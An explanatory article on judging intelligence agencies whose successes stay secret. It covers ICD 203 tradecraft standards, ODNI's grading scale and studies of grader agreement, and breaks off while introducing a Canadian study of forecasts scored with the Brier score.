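# How intelligence agencies are evaluated when their successes stay secret

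## Why secret successes make an agency hard to judge

Intelligence agencies gather information for a government, much of it secretly, and explain what it means for the government's decisions. The United States has eighteen such organisations, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They cost billions of dollars, and politicians regularly ask what the money buys. That question is harder to answer for a spy agency than for a hospital or a tax office, because most of the evidence is secret and some of the best work prevents something from happening.

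### What an agency produces

In *The Intelligence Cycle*, a public account from 2004, the CIA described its work as a loop of five steps. Officials request information. Officers collect raw material, specialists make it usable (for example, by breaking codes or translating), and analysts write it up. The finished report goes back to the officials, whose next questions start the loop again.

Finished intelligence is a written assessment that analysts produce from raw information, such as an intercepted phone call, for officials to use. The analyst has to decide how far to trust the information, compare it with everything else the agency knows, and explain what follows from it. The assessment may be shorter than a page or as long as a book. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' collective judgement.

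A customer is an official, commander or agency that receives intelligence and may act on it. US law names the main ones, and ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists them: the President, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments and agencies, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders, and Congress. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies.)

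Collecting, analysing and warning are separate jobs, and an agency can do one well and another badly. If a neighbouring army moves towards a border, collection might mean photographing its tanks by satellite. Analysis might mean concluding that the army could attack within two weeks but probably will not, because it has brought no field hospitals. Warning means telling a customer about the danger clearly and early enough for them to act. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) gives the example of the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. The journalist Ben Caspit put part of the blame on delivery, because Israeli intelligence had begun leaving material in a database for officials to search instead of sending reports to the people who needed them. If he is right, better collection would not have fixed that part of the problem.

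Classification legally restricts information to people whom the government has vetted and who need it for their work. In the United States, the level, from confidential up to top secret, depends on how much damage disclosure would do. Often the main danger is that a report would reveal its source. A report that quotes a minister's private phone call may contain only gossip, but if it leaks, the minister learns that someone is listening and changes phones. Agencies therefore have reason to keep accurate reports secret even when they are dull and years old.

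### Public failures, hidden successes

Kennedy (1961), in *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*, told CIA staff, "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted." He was partly being kind, since he was giving a medal to the departing director in November, seven months after the CIA's landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba had publicly collapsed. But the agency's failures do get more public attention than its successes, for more than one reason.

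Large intelligence failures are visible to the public. When an attack kills people, the legislature wants to know why nobody foresaw it. The attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion each led to a commission of inquiry that published its findings at length. Successes get no similar public inquiry. An agency that explains how it discovered a plot may lose the source that revealed it. If the police arrest the plotters early, nobody can be certain that they would have carried out the plot, and a warning that makes officials take precautions may prevent the event it predicted.

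On the question of credit, John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA, used the example of Libya, whose leader Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his weapons of mass destruction. The public saw a triumph of diplomacy, but according to Riehle, it followed six months of intensive intelligence work. Thomas Fingar, once a senior US intelligence official, complained that Washington recognises only two outcomes, policy success and intelligence failure. McLaughlin and Fingar both had an interest in defending their profession, but the Libyan case does show that a success can be public while the agency's part in it stays hidden.

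Secrecy creates a sampling problem for evaluators. One agency might get 50 of its 1,000 judgements wrong in a year, while another gets 300 of 1,000 wrong. If five mistakes from each are dramatic enough to reach the newspapers, the two agencies have the same public record. Readers can't work out an error rate from a list of known failures because they don't know how many judgements the agency made or how many of its errors never became public.

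After a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit at Christmas 2009, politicians declared that the system had failed. William Nolte, a research professor at the University of Maryland, discussed the reaction in *Evaluating Intelligence*, a column for AFCEA, an American defence and intelligence association. He had worked out for his students how many flights had entered the country since the 2001 attacks. The number was very large, and none of those flights had ended in a successful attack with civilian deaths. This puts the outcry in proportion, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the agencies performed, since a run of safe flights might also mean that few people tried, and on the Detroit flight the bomb did not work. Nolte did not claim to have a measure of performance, but he asked for one that people could apply on any routine day, before a failure shapes the debate.

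Secrecy also benefits agencies. When a director tells a committee that the agency has stopped many attacks he cannot discuss, he may be telling the truth, but outsiders cannot check. Bad forecasts about countries that never made the news stay secret, just as good ones do, so outsiders cannot assume that the hidden part of the record is better than the visible part.

### Three yardsticks that disagree

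In 2012 the scholar Stephen Marrin reviewed the criteria people most often use to judge intelligence analysis. The three main ones are whether the analysis was accurate, whether it kept the government from being surprised, and whether it influenced policy. Riehle later built on Marrin's review.

Accuracy, avoiding surprise and influence are each poor standards when used alone. Strict accuracy would require every judgement to be right. A more reasonable standard is a batting average, the share of judgements that prove right, but nobody knows what an agency's average is or should be. Succeeding three times in ten makes a baseball hitter a star, but the same rate might not be good for an analyst. Avoiding surprise would require something close to omniscience, because a determined enemy works hard to be surprising and can change plans on the last day. Influence depends as much on the customer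 as on the report. Customers tend to welcome analysis that agrees with them, so an agency could raise its influence by flattering them.

Measures of an agency's performance also conflict. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, reviewed 36 of its own papers on Communist intentions and found that events had proved only three wrong. That record looks respectable for accuracy, but in the same years the committee had entirely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950. A score based only on the committee's papers could not count these failures to warn.

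In October 1990 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on the future of Yugoslavia. *Yugoslavia Transformed* predicted that the country would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two, and that economic reform would not save it. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the following June. The forecast was bold, specific and largely right, but it had little effect on American policy.

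The CIA later published *CIA Support to Policymakers*, an inquiry by Treverton and Miles, two researchers from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, into why the estimate that Yugoslavia would break up had little influence. In Riehle's summary, they found that senior officials were focused on unrest in the Soviet Union, and that Germany's recent reunification made it harder to believe that another European country was about to split. Two of the most important readers, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and did not like the conclusion. The estimate also offered its readers no course of action, since it concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity.

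This report is hard to grade on both influence and accuracy. It seems to fail on influence, but an official who read that there was little to be done, and then did little, was arguably following it. Its high mark for accuracy is also open to question. The passage quoted in the State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* says that a full-scale war between the republics was unlikely, although the report also predicted bitter and intractable violence between communities. War broke out in Croatia in 1991 and in Bosnia in 1992. Two honest graders could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong, because it depends on what counts as a full-scale war between republics.

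### Process, judgement and effect

Scholars disagree about how to judge intelligence agencies because they disagree about what the agencies are for. The largest group of recent writers holds that an agency exists to be useful, either by helping officials make better decisions or by giving the public security worth the budget. Others judge an agency by its failures, asking whether the government was taken by surprise. A third group thinks that, because the future is uncertain for everyone, the fair test is how well analysts estimate the odds and convey them. A fourth judges the rigour of the work, meaning whether it uses sound methods or follows written standards.

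These positions are compatible in theory, since rigorous work should produce more accurate judgements, and accurate judgements should help the customer. But these links have rarely been tested inside working agencies, so an evaluator who has measured rigour cannot assume that the work is also accurate and useful.

It helps to judge process, accuracy and effect separately, roughly as Riehle does, who spent more than thirty years as a counterintelligence analyst in the US government. Process covers whether the analysts weighed their sources, admitted their doubts and considered other explanations. The US agencies have a directive, ICD 203, that sets out such standards. Accuracy is whether events bore out the judgement. Effect is whether a customer did something different because of the report, and whether that was an improvement.

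A sound process can yield a wrong answer. If an analyst carefully estimates a 20 per cent chance of a coup, and the estimate is a good one, a coup will occur in about one such case out of five. When that happens, a colleague who guessed that the coup was certain will look wiser. A single outcome is very weak evidence of which of them to trust next time, which is the main reason for judging the process. A grader can also examine the reasoning on the day the report comes out, while a forecast about a foreign government may take years to come true or fail.

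Judging reports by their care and sourcing has an equally clear weakness. Careful, well-cited reports can be wrong repeatedly if the agency has no good sources on the subject, and the citations don't help a customer who needs to know about a coup.

Effect is the hardest of the three to see, even from inside the agency. Riehle recalls that a few days after one of his reports reached the customer, an operation took place that matched what he had written. The customer sent no feedback, and Riehle never found out whether his report had anything to do with the operation.

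### The four choices an evaluator makes

Anyone judging an agency must first decide whether to judge one report, a year's reports, the warning system or the whole organisation. Within each of these, they must also decide whether to examine the process, the judgement or the effect. These choices limit what the evaluation can find. The British review of 1951 assessed written papers honestly, but it had to go beyond its own count to mention Berlin and Korea.

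An evaluator needs a standard, preferably one set before anyone knows the results. Someone who chooses the standard afterwards can pass the Yugoslavia estimate for forecasting the break-up, or fail it for its sentence about war or because nobody acted on it.

An evaluation also depends on which files the evaluator may read and whom the evaluator may question. Agencies have refused access even on mild subjects. In 1993 President Clinton ordered a review of how well the whole US government performed, and one of its recommendations was that the intelligence agencies should respond better to their customers. Congress asked its auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, to check whether agencies were carrying out the recommendations. By January 1996 the auditors reported that the Director of Central Intelligence would not hand over the documents. The CIA held that only particular committees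 of Congress had the right to oversee intelligence. The public record still does not show whether the agencies' service to their customers improved.

The remaining choice is how independent the evaluation should be, which depends on who employs the evaluator, who can change the findings, and who decides whether anyone else reads them. The Yugoslavia inquiry was partly independent. Treverton and Miles worked outside the CIA, but the CIA published their inquiry, and an intelligence agency can accept a finding that its analysts were right and officials did not listen. They also faulted the estimate for offering no options. Independence is usually hardest to get where access is best, because the people who can already see everything tend to be current or former agency employees, while an outsider with no ties to the agency may spend months getting access.

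The same problem now arises with government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. If their testers find a dangerous ability and the developer removes it before release, the public sees no harm and no success. Governments are also classifying more of what the testers find.

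## Grading reports against written standards

A government can judge its analysts' process by having trained readers grade their reports. The United States has required this by law since 2004, when Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act after inquiries into the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken reports on Iraqi weapons. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and required the director to make one person or office responsible for the quality of finished intelligence.

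That office must regularly review reports in detail, as Bishop explains in *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024), a paper from the agencies' own university. The office sends its findings to the intelligence committees of Congress, the heads of the agencies and the people who train analysts. Under the Act, reviewers should check whether a report drew on all available sources, described how reliable they were, expressed its uncertainty properly, kept facts apart from assumptions and, where appropriate, considered alternatives.

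### What ICD 203 asks of a report

ODNI expanded that list into ICD 203 in 2007 and rewrote the directive in 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards, which analysts know by one-word nicknames.

| Nickname | What a report should do |
|---|---|
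| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Say how likely its main judgements are, how confident the analysts are, and why |
| Distinguishing | Keep the underlying intelligence apart from assumptions and judgements |
| Alternatives | Weigh other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| Relevance | Address what the customer needs to know and what follows from it |
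| Logic | Put the main message first and support it with coherent reasoning |
| Consistency | Say whether the judgement has changed since earlier reports, and why |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement the information allows, without dodging hard calls |
| Visual | Use maps, charts or images where they help |

For uncertainty, the directive fixes the vocabulary. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must choose from seven steps, each with two permitted wordings.

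| Wording | Alternative wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A report should not mix the two columns of wording unless it tells readers that the terms mean the same thing. It also must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood describes the event, and confidence describes the analyst's grounds for the estimate. Someone who has tested a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even.

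The agencies have struggled with this distinction for years. In a 2019 paper released by ODNI (2024), researchers at the National Intelligence University traced the problem to the 2007 directive, which asked for confidence levels without defining them. Each agency developed its own criteria, and senior customers complained that they could not tell what the levels meant. The 2015 rule about separate sentences was supposed to help, but the researchers found that the confusion continued and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most reports. They also asked whether the agencies should use confidence levels at all. A grader marking the uncertainty standard faces the same problem, because two agencies may use "high confidence" differently and both believe they are following the directive.

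The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* criticizes the percentages that ICD 203 attaches to words such as "likely". Its author, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny share used the ICD 203 framework. The author wants four steps instead of seven and complains that the scale makes analysts think in increments of five percentage points. That complaint is overstated, since "unlikely" and "likely" each span 25 points. The framework's rare use is more troubling, because the author also says that analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" all the time. This suggests that they use the approved words without having the approved numbers in mind.

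ODNI has amended the directive since 2015 without changing the nine standards. A December 2022 amendment made ODNI's analytic ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, more independent. Another amendment requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. The latest revision dates from June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community website.

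The U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires a yearly survey of intelligence staff about objectivity. For two years, five agencies must also ask the people who produce their reports whether they see bias or politicisation, which kinds of report are most prone to it, and whether they raised their concerns with anyone. Training in the standards must be a separate course and teach analysts how to complain. An annual report must now list every intelligence product referred to the ombuds or an equivalent official.

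Another bill would put ICD 203 itself into statute, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). This matters because a director can amend a directive with a signature, and an agency can use the standards against its own analysts' work, as the CIA did when it withdrew reports.

### How a report gets its marks

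Each year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence chooses regions or subjects for review. Its Analytic Integrity and Standards group then grades a sample of reports from every agency, hundreds in all. Sampling keeps the graders from seeing only public failures, as outsiders do, but it works only if the graders choose the reports, since an agency choosing its own would send its best.

The graders use the Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards, a 26-page document that ODNI last revised in November 2015. ODNI does not appear to have published it, but Tim van Gelder, a member of SWARM, a University of Melbourne research project on analytical reasoning, has described it in detail. For each standard, it gives a definition, instructions for awarding one of four grades, and about a page of further guidance. The grades are poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3).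 Two graders assess a report, discuss it and agree on grades, with written comments on each standard. A third person checks their work, and the results go into a database.

The accuracy standard has three grades, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how plainly analysts commit to a judgement. They do not record whether the judgement came true, which the graders often could not know when they read the report. A reader could easily mistake an agency's high score on "accuracy" for a record of correct judgements.

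The scale also covers only the nine tradecraft standards. It has no separate grade for timeliness, objectivity or political independence, so a report that reached its customer a day too late could still earn top marks. ODNI does ask about objectivity and political independence in a confidential annual survey of thousands of analysts and managers.

ODNI reports its findings to Congress annually. Agencies run their own reviews against the same standards and send ODNI a yearly account. The results are also supposed to change how analysts write. According to Bishop, ODNI publishes exemplary reports each year and explains their grades. It has compiled a classified collection of good practice and then a version for wider circulation, and has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards for analysts to wear on their lanyards. Editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence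 Agency, where Bishop worked, tried labelling each correction with the standard it served. They thought analysts might accept an edit more readily if it was labelled "sourcing" or "logic" than if it seemed to reflect the editor's taste.

Combining nine grades into one mark is harder than it looks, and the rating scale includes no instructions for it. The choice of method can determine which report ranks higher. Van Gelder did not know whether ODNI computes overall scores, but he expected managers to want a single number.

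Two invented reports assess the chance of a coup. Report A is well presented, with a good map, and carefully explains how the agency's view has changed, but its argument is thin. Report B has strong sources and a tight argument, but it has no visuals and barely mentions earlier reports. This example omits the accuracy standard because its grades have no numbers.

| Standard | Report A | Report B |
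|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 2 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | 2 | 2 |
| Alternatives | 1 | 2 |
| Logic | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance | 3 | 2 |
| Consistency | 3 | 1 |
| Visual | 3 | 0 |
| **Equal weights** | **16** | **15** |
| **Evidence and reasoning doubled** | **23** | **27** |

With equal weights, A scores one point higher than B. If the five standards from sourcing to logic count double, because they concern evidence and reasoning, the same grades put B ahead by four points.

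Doubling is only one remedy. When evaluators add up marks, a report can make serious errors of logic and recover the points elsewhere. Mark Burgman, an environmental scientist who studies expert judgement, has argued for rules instead. A rule might say that no report can be good overall unless its logic is good, and report A would fail it. Multiplying the grades would also penalize a severe weakness, but here it would give report B a total of zero for having no map. Van Gelder adds that the right weights probably vary with the kind of report, since a two-paragraph warning and a long estimate need different things. Evaluators should fix the weights before they see the results.

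### Whether two graders would agree

A grade is of little use if it depends on who reads the report. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different graders agree when they score the same report. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) was the first published study to measure it for the ODNI scale, using two experiments.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Marks vary partly because some reports really are better than others, and partly because graders disagree about the same report. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the reports. In simplified form, if the marks of *k* graders are averaged:

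ICC = R / (R + D/*k*)

Here R is the variance between reports and D is the variance between graders marking the same report. If R and D are both 6, a single grader's scores have an ICC of 6/12, or 0.5. Averaging the scores of three graders cuts the grader variance to 2 and raises the ICC to 6/8, or 0.75. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and anything higher is excellent.

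In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London graded 27 reports, with three students grading each report. They knew marking schemes from university but had no experience of intelligence work. The reports answered invented problems that contained all the information needed to solve them, so a good answer was recognisable. The students had about half an hour to study a slightly simplified version of the scale, which left out the consistency standard because it doesn't apply to reports with no predecessors.

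The second experiment used 36 new students and 13 of the same reports. This time the students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on grades for a practice report. Some students did not turn up, so only ten reports had three graders.

Marcoci and colleagues combined the grades in two ways. One gave every criterion equal weight. The other, which they called weighted, used a table of minimum grades for each level. To reach the top level, for example, a report had to be excellent on some criteria and at least good on the rest.

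| | Untrained | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 36 |
| Reports in the ICC calculation | 27 | 10 |
| ICC, equal weights (95% interval) | 0.294 (−0.330 to 0.654) | 0.612 (−0.101 to 0.894) |
| ICC, weighted (95% interval) | about 0 (−1.607 to 0.322) | 0.491 (−0.444 to 0.861) |
| Correlation with expert ratings, equal weights | 0.293 | 0.614 |
| Correlation with expert ratings, weighted | 0.262 | 0.512 |

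Agreement seems to have improved greatly, from poor to good with equal weights and from none to fair with the minimum grades. The typical gap between two students' marks for the same report narrowed less, from 5.4 points to 4.1 on a scale of 24. Agreement improved on uncertainty, alternatives, relevance and visuals, but not on sourcing, logic or accuracy, which are arguably the standards that matter most.

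The confidence intervals are very wide. With equal weights, the calibrated students' result is compatible with anything from no agreement at all to near-perfect agreement, and it overlaps heavily with the untrained result. (An ICC estimate can fall below zero when graders differ more about the same report than the reports differ from each other, and researchers read that as no reliability.)

The design may also have made the training look more effective than it was. Marcoci and colleagues chose the 13 reports because they had produced the worst agreement in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would be expected to improve in a second round even without training. The students who calibrated together also graded the same report. If one group had agreed to grade harshly, its report would have received three low marks, which would have counted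 in the ICC as a real difference between reports.

The comparison with experts is more reassuring. Members of the SWARM team, who knew the problems well, had rated the same reports by a different method, and the students' marks were much closer to theirs after calibration. If calibration had only taught the students to mark alike, it would not obviously have brought them closer to experts they had never met. But the experts were the project's own researchers and ODNI's research arm funded the work, so this was not an outside check on ODNI.

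Using students made it possible to isolate the effect of training, because none of them had an analyst's habits. The results don't show how well professionals grade reports. ODNI's graders have far more practice, which should help them, but they also grade real reports on questions with no known answer, which should make agreement harder. Nobody has published a measurement of which effect is larger.

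A follow-up fixed some of these faults. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) paid 15 people with experience of marking essays to grade the same 64 reports over four days. The graders first trained together for two hours on sample reports, then worked alone. Because every grader marked every report, the estimates were much more precise.

| Graders averaged | ICC | 95% interval |
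|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.268 to 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.196 to 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.416 to 0.800 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.846 to 0.936 |

A lone grader was unreliable even after training. The 2018 figures fit this because they also describe the average of three graders, and by the formula above, 0.612 for three corresponds to about 0.34 for one. Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three graders. They also found that dropping the visual criterion raised the three-grader figure to 0.759, almost as much as hiring three more graders would.

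ODNI also involves three people in each evaluation, but its first two graders discuss and agree on one set of marks, whereas the experiment averaged independent marks. Discussion can catch a misreading, but it can also let the more senior or more stubborn grader win, and the database would then not record the disagreement. Programme managers can check for this by having graders record their own marks before they talk. Sending some reports to two separate teams and comparing the results would also help.

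### What the scale rewards

Graders can agree and still reward the wrong thing. After the 2019 experiment, the 15 graders filled in a questionnaire and discussed the scale in a focus group. Several complained of box-ticking. One felt that a report earned marks just for having headings, even when they organized the information badly. Another had seen a report score very well for its clear message although it did not answer the question. A report that gave a probability without explaining it could get "fair" for its handling of uncertainty, while one that tried to explain and got it wrong lost marks.

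That last complaint should worry an agency because analysts learn what graders reward. A cautious analyst will leave out an explanation if attempting one is riskier.

Van Gelder thinks the design of the scale encourages this. To grade the distinguishing standard properly, a grader has to work out what the report assumes, including anything left unstated. That is hard, and a tired grader may simply look for a sentence labelled as an assumption. Some standards cover several things at once. A report may describe its sources meticulously but not its methods, yet the grader can give only one grade for sourcing. Other standards overlap. Much intelligence work consists of comparing rival explanations to find the one that best explains the evidence, so a grader can hardly judge logic without also judging alternatives.

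He also questions how much work the scale requires. Graders must confirm that every virtue is present, which might take as much thought as writing the report if done thoroughly. He suggests that they could instead start from full marks and deduct for faults. An experienced reader can often spot a bad argument quickly without going through 26 pages of guidance, though a beginner may need even more guidance than that. Deducting for faults would probably be faster, but authors would learn less about what they did well, and the law calls for the results to be used in training.

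Some practitioners have similar doubts about the standards themselves. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". It points out that the standards suit long written reports, while customers increasingly read dashboards and maps, and that a polished graphic can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. It also proposes extending the standards to AI tools, so that analysts would have to record which model they used and what data went into it.

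### Whether good workmanship makes judgements right

The grading programme is based on the assumption that well-made reports are more often right. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers wrote in 2011 that the agencies had "tacitly placed a massive institutional bet" on this assumption. Marcoci and colleagues, who quote them, tested whether graders agree and whether they recognise good reasoning, but left the link to accuracy for later work.

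In the 2019 study, grades on the accuracy criterion had little to do with grades on the other criteria (a correlation of 0.19). Despite its name, that criterion measures how clearly a report states a judgement, not whether the judgement is right. The low correlation is a small reason for caution, because it suggests that a report can earn marks for sourcing and logic without giving the customer a clear judgement that events could later prove wrong.

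Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, put the objection more strongly, arguing that the agencies' ideas of good practice came from the common sense of respected insiders rather than systematic testing, and that some of these practices may make analysis worse. ICD 203 directs analysts to use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias. One review that Marcoci and colleagues cite looked at 12 reasoning techniques from an official handbook. Researchers had studied only six, three had credible studies behind them, and just one had consistently worked.

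Such techniques could also do harm. An exercise that corrects overconfidence may make an analyst too timid, and splitting one hard judgement into several easier ones creates more chances for error. Mandel and Tetlock suggest this harm as a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that ICD 203 as a whole lowers accuracy.

Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the writing of the standards as ODNI's first head of analysis, defended them at a 2008 conference, saying that grading results from thousands of reports showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better". Bishop likewise writes that rigour has steadily improved, as measured by ODNI's and the agencies' own graders. But those graders measure how well reports meet the standards, so marks would rise whether analysis was improving or analysts had learned to write for the graders.

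Bishop says many critics accept a more modest defence, that the standards improve the weakest analysis even if they do not improve the best. For example, a rule that analysts must describe their sources makes it harder to hide a weak source behind a confident sentence. The experiments support a limited version of this defence. People with less than an hour's practice came closer to expert opinion about which reports were well reasoned, so the standards seem to capture something real about reasoning. The historian Richard Immerman went further in 2011, writing that a small set of studies had found a correlation between outstanding tradecraft and accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues did not have access to those studies.

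Even perfect grading would miss some failures. Before the Iraq war, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants was an informant code-named Curve Ball. The only American intelligence official who had met him told the CIA that he doubted the man's credibility. A manager on the agency's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", though he thought they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. If a doubt like that never reaches a report's authors, they can describe their source in good faith and still get a respectable grade. To catch the missing warning, a grader would have to see the correspondence as well as the report.

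An agency could test whether workmanship is linked to accuracy by grading a large set of forecasts when analysts write them, then checking whether the well-graded ones were right more often. It would have to compare forecasts of similar difficulty, because careful analysts may be given the harder questions. ICD 203 has made this test easier, because an analyst who writes that a coup is "likely" by June commits to a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, which somebody can check against what happened.

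## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Most of the work in scoring an agency's forecasts comes before the arithmetic, which takes a few minutes. Someone has to find the forecasts in the agency's reports, turn words like "likely" into numbers, decide exactly what would count as the event, and find out whether it happened. A careless choice at any of these steps can make the agency look much better or worse than it is.

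### From prose to forecasts

A page of finished intelligence mixes different kinds of statement. "The president will probably dismiss his defence minister by March" is a forecast. "If the minister goes, the army will probably split" is a conditional forecast, and nobody can score it unless the minister goes. "The president distrusts the army because of the last coup attempt" is an explanation, and outsiders may never learn whether it was right. An evaluator needs a written rule for which statements to extract and must apply it to every report in the sample, because people who pick forecasts from memory tend to pick the ones that became famous.

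Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, thought the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean favourable odds, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. An evaluator who found the phrase in a file would not know whether to score it as 30 or 70 per cent.

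Ideally, analysts would record a numerical probability when they write the report, even if customers see only the words. Otherwise the evaluator can use a fixed table to convert the words to numbers. Under the ICD 203 scale, for example, "likely" could become 67.5 per cent, the middle of its range. A table is easy to use and treats every report alike, but it loses information. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world politics into the coarser categories that ordinary phrases allow. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even with the categories recommended to US analysts. For phrases that no table covers, the evaluator can ask several people to read the report and say what probability it conveys.

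A forecast's event must be defined as carefully as its probability. Philip Tetlock uses a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will there be widespread violence?" fails this test. In *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) give an invented example of a more precise question, which is whether fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 of their members within a week, with at least ten deaths on each side, before a fixed date. Anyone can settle that from news reports, but it is narrower than the original prediction. If 90 people died every week for months, the analysts who predicted widespread violence would feel vindicated, but the scorer would still record that the event did not happen.

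The people who record outcomes should not have written the report or know what it predicted. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) cites Tetlock's finding that political experts misremembered their own forecasts, shifting them by 10 to 15 percentage points towards what had happened. Vague wording makes this easier, because an analyst who wrote that a coup "could occur" can sincerely remember having expected it or having doubted it.

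### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast, *o* is the outcome and *N* is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A 90 per cent forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.81, while a 60 per cent forecast scores 0.36.

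Suppose two analysts forecast the same ten events, and eight of them happen. Analyst A gives every event an 80 per cent chance and scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16. Analyst B gives 95 per cent to the eight that happen and 20 per cent to the two that do not, and scores (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.04) / 10, or 0.01.

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the share of events that then happen. If Analyst A gives each of ten events an 80 per cent chance and eight happen, A's calibration is perfect. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A's forecasts show no discrimination because they are all the same, so they would not help a customer who could prepare for only some of the events decide which to choose.

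A standard formula splits the Brier score accordingly:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of all the forecast events that happened. A forecaster who gave *p* as the probability every time would get this score. To find the other two parts, the evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share of events that happened in each group and *p*. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts.

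| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | **0.16** | **0.01** |

B is slightly worse calibrated than A, because the events B gave a 95 per cent chance all happened and none of those it gave a 20 per cent chance did. But nobody would prefer A's forecasts on that account. An agency that publishes only its calibration could therefore be hiding forecasts that are of little use.

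The Brier score, on which lower is better, also gives analysts a reason to be honest. An analyst who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50 per cent, and 0.30 by saying the event is certain. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, contrast this with the batting average, which counts "likely" and "almost certain" equally as hits when the event happens.

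Even when forecasters give honest probabilities, their Brier scores are not comparable if some had easier questions. Someone who correctly gives every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads will average 0.25, while someone who correctly gives a 1 in 13 chance that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace will average about 0.07, although neither could forecast any better. An analyst can also lower their average by adding easy forecasts, such as that Switzerland will not invade France. Anyone reading an agency's Brier score needs to know what the questions were and who chose them.

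### Six years of Canadian forecasts

The best-documented attempt to score an agency's forecasts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined the work of 15 analysts between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for the Privy Council Office and senior officials across the government.

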